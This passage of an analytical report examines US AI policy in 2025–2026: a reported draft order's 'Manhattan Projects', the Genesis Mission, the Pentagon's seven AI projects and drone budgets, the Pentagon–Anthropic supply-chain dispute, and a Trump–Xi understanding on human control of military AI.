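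Nothing public ties this draft to an order that Trump signed. Its one known heading, "Make America First in AI", appears in none of the four orders. The orders share little vocabulary with the draft: "minimally burdensome" in December 2025 and "overly burdensome regulation" in June 2026. The closest match is in CAISI's instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments. The draft uses the same two adjectives in reverse order. Opponents of regulation use such words so often that the overlap is poor evidence of copying.

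The overlap in substance also has a simpler explanation. Before the draft became public, Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and a government that repeals an order will normally want to review what agencies did under it. Executive Order 14179 takes up only two pages of the Federal Register and includes no military project or new testing body. If officials started from the 2024 draft, they left out most of what the Post had reported. They may have borrowed a clause or two, but only the draft's text or an account from someone who worked on it could show that.

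### AFPI's later position

AFPI committed substantial funding to AI policy only after most of these decisions. On 24 November 2025, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million initiative, and published its *America First AI Agenda*. It said the agenda aligned with work the administration had already begun. AFPI may have taken some ideas from the White House. For example, the agenda's "crash program" to track AI projects in hostile countries resembles a recommendation in the July Action Plan to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI.

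The America First Policy Institute's closest proposals to the draft's "Manhattan Projects" were a pilot "maximum-security" data centre for sensitive government work and research to make AI in high-security settings reliably "follow commander intent". Both have military uses, but they are specific proposals on a much smaller scale.

The agenda departs from the usual case for deregulation in what it would demand of AI companies. It would bar chatbots from sexual conversations with minors and "require or incentivize" developers to publish serious security incidents and evaluations of their systems. Three weeks later, AFPI's *An America First Federal AI Framework* (Mahmood and Burtell, 2025) dropped the option of incentives and called for a federal law requiring companies to publish security incidents and tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. That overlaps with the safety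 reporting that Trump had ended in January, though Biden's order had companies report to the government rather than the public.

In their response to Executive Order 14365, Mahmood and Burtell praised the order but asked the administration to use it against "only the most egregious state excesses" and to spare transparency and child safety laws like those in Utah and Arkansas. They also repeated the agenda's request that Congress authorise and fund CAISI.

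During 2026, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) focused its AI work more on security. Its page of recent work lists an April court brief supporting the government in its dispute with Anthropic and a May article on defending against hackers who use AI. AFPI's director of AI welcomed Trump's June order the day he signed it. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, approved of letting "our national security enterprise" test the most powerful models in a "voluntary and timely manner", and said that the offices involved now had to build the expertise to do it. AFPI does not call for an industry-led testing agency in any of these documents.

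## Military and scientific "Manhattan Projects" under Trump, 2025 to 2026

Trump has signed no known order launching a series of military "Manhattan Projects". Officials and commentators have nevertheless used the name for several programmes, and Malmgren (2026) applied it to AI as a whole in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*. The closest match to the draft is a list of seven AI projects the Pentagon set out in January 2026. Much larger sums would go to drones and military data centres, but Congress had not approved that money by early December.

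| | Military purpose | Money | Who runs it | One or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft, as reported | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Several |
| Stargate | No | Private | OpenAI and SoftBank | One venture |
| Genesis Mission | Partly | Federal, from existing budgets | Energy Department | One platform, many research problems |
| Pentagon AI projects | Yes | Federal, no published sum for each | Pentagon's AI office and military commands | Seven |
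| Drones and military data centres | Yes | Federal, $84 billion requested for 2027 | Pentagon | Two programmes |

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate at the White House. Stargate is a venture to build data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI said the venture planned to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

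Stargate is a mainly commercial project, run by companies with private money, though some commentators called it a new Manhattan Project and its budget was large enough for the comparison. OpenAI said the data centres would help protect national security, but a company could say that of almost any large American computing project. Trump's contribution was a promise to use emergency powers to speed up construction and power supply. Stargate is also older than the draft, since the press reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a giant data centre of that name.

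### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission has a better claim to the name because Trump made the comparison himself. His executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), signed on 24 November 2025, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Some officials went further and compared the two in scale, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

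Trump told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform". It would bring together the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories, commercial cloud computing, robotic laboratories and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the data to train AI models for particular sciences. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would then help test hypotheses and run experiments.

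The order set a quick timetable:

- **23 January 2026 (60 days):** the energy secretary lists at least 20 scientific problems for the platform to work on.
- **22 February (90 days):** the department identifies the computers it can use.
- **24 March (120 days):** it chooses the first datasets and models, and plans how to add more.
- **22 July (240 days):** it reviews which laboratories can run experiments under AI direction.
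- **21 August (270 days):** it seeks to demonstrate a first working version on at least one of the problems.

The priority fields were manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. All have civilian uses, and most have military ones. The Energy Department also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, so the platform could well serve weapons research. But in an announcement carried by NETL, one of its laboratories, the department said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

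The order provided no new money, which only Congress could approve, and several of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations". In December 2025 the Energy Department announced about $320 million of investment under the Genesis name, and in February 2026 it published a list of 26 problems.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion at today's prices. Apollo cost about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion today. Chessen and Martell put either programme's annual spending, scaled to today's economy, at roughly $100 billion, about 300 times the amount announced in December. This comparison somewhat understates Genesis's resources, because it can use supercomputers and data that the government has already paid for, while the wartime project had to build whole factories from nothing. Even so, Genesis resembles the earlier programmes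 in its deadlines and rhetoric rather than its budget.

The Genesis Mission probably draws more on the AI Action Plan of July 2025 than on the draft order. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, linked the mission to the plan's promise to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI.

### The Pentagon's seven projects

The Action Plan's proposals for the Pentagon were fairly modest. They included a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, a programme to automate office work, and agreements giving the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centres. It did not recommend a crash programme to build a particular weapon.

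Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in an AI strategy that he signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, was to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

1. **Swarm Forge** brings military units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
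2. **Agent Network** develops AI agents to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles.
3. **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations for trying out tactics.
4. **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
5. **Project Grant** is meant to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", a description that leaves its actual work unclear.
6. **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.
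7. **Enterprise Agents** develops AI agents for administrative work.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the projects, publishes the same list. The list fits the draft well on two of the four points of comparison, military purpose and number of projects. The government pays for the projects and officials are in charge of them, although companies supply much of the technology.

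The projects look much less like the Manhattan Project itself. Hegseth gave each one a single leader and required monthly demonstrations and a first user trial within six months. He wanted small teams to compete, under a heading that ranked competition above "Centralized Planning". The wartime project depended on central planning and was far too big for a small team. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mainly office software. The strategy gives no budget for any of the seven projects, so nobody outside the government can tell whether any is large. It mentions special initiatives in classified annexes, which could include something closer to a secret wartime project.

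The department had already begun some of this work when it launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, a month before the strategy, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The platform started with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined in August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

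In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that his office had launched all seven projects and that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users, about 40% of the department's staff. Users had access to over 60,000 AI agents. Many people have tried the tools, but these numbers don't measure how much the tools help them.

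Stanley's most striking claims concerned Maven, an older system that began in 2017 as a way to search drone video for threats and now combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders. He said that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, a campaign in the Middle East during which Iran struck back at data centres in the Gulf. He also said that they had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but a page later he described a cut from weeks to hours. He may have been timing different steps. Either way, the results are weak evidence about the seven new projects, since Maven is seven years older than the draft.

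Agent Network officially launched on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the six-month deadline. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stated that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Commanders who receive options this quickly may also feel pressed to choose just as quickly, and their decisions may then be a weak check on the system.

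The project builds on technology from Palantir, one of the contractors the Washington Post had expected to benefit from more military spending on AI. It also uses software from Lumbra, a newer company, which is some evidence that start-ups are getting a share of defence work, as Andreessen and Horowitz had hoped.

### Drones and data centres

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 came closer to the scale of the Manhattan Project. It included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that works on drones and other autonomous systems. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had received in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the increase as probably the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

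A further $29.5 billion was for the "AI Arsenal", a network of secure data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Stanley said national centres drawing at least 100 megawatts would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to local needs, and portable units of up to one megawatt would go to the front. He said the department would coordinate construction with the Genesis Mission.

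The two requests add up to $84.1 billion for one year, not far below Chessen and Martell's $100 billion. The AI Arsenal also resembles the original Manhattan Project in that the government would own hardened, secret facilities at several sites. If the drafters wanted large state-funded military projects, this was the closest the administration came to proposing them.

Congress has been less generous. Only about $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the ordinary budget. Most of the rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). In July, Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the department's ambitions lacked secure funding. By late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the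 Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for a reconciliation bill (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

Coons is a Democrat, but the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee also seems to have doubted that the reconciliation bill would pass. The committee's *Defense, 2027* moved nearly $69 billion of the money requested through reconciliation into the regular defence bill. It added $3 billion for DAWG, about 5% of what the Pentagon requested. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the full request has little chance of passing after that.

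On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star commander. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it into initial operation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Like the Manhattan Project, the command would give one officer broad authority over an urgent technology programme, but Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap drones, whereas the wartime project produced a few extremely expensive bombs.

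Two other programmes fit the "Manhattan Projects" label less well. Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, is military, state-funded and very large, but the Republican platform had promised it separately and it is not mainly an AI project. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) listed Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, which suggests a committee for coordinating policy rather than a weapons programme. The name follows a 29 September order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

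### The dispute with Anthropic

The draft reportedly would have relied on industry both to evaluate AI models and to help develop military technology. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how those two roles can conflict.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told the department to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days.

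The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company's products out of defence work. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

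On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. AFPI's April court brief for the government fits its call for AI that will "follow commander intent".

The government has a reasonable case in principle. A company that sells missiles does not choose their targets, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If a supplier could withdraw or alter a model during a war because it disapproved of an operation, commanders could not safely depend on that model.

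But a developer also knows more than most customers about where its model fails. If it believes the model is too unreliable to control a weapon without supervision, it is making a judgement about safety as well as politics, and an industry-led evaluation system would depend on such judgements. Companies will be slower to report these limits if they could lose government business by doing so.

The court's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer that updates its models can influence them. Hegseth wants the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, a policy that makes the Pentagon more dependent on the companies whose influence it fears. Government-owned data centres would only partly reduce this dependence, because the department would still need outside companies to supply most of the best models.

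### The understanding with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), but neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. China said more generally in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

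The reported understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person launches a drone swarm and leaves the rest to software. Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, would meet either standard, while a future drone force might meet only the looser one. Neither side has described a way to check what the other does.

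Anthropic had asked for a similar limit on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to put it in a contract, which a court might have enforced, but Trump appears to have agreed to something like it when talking with Xi.
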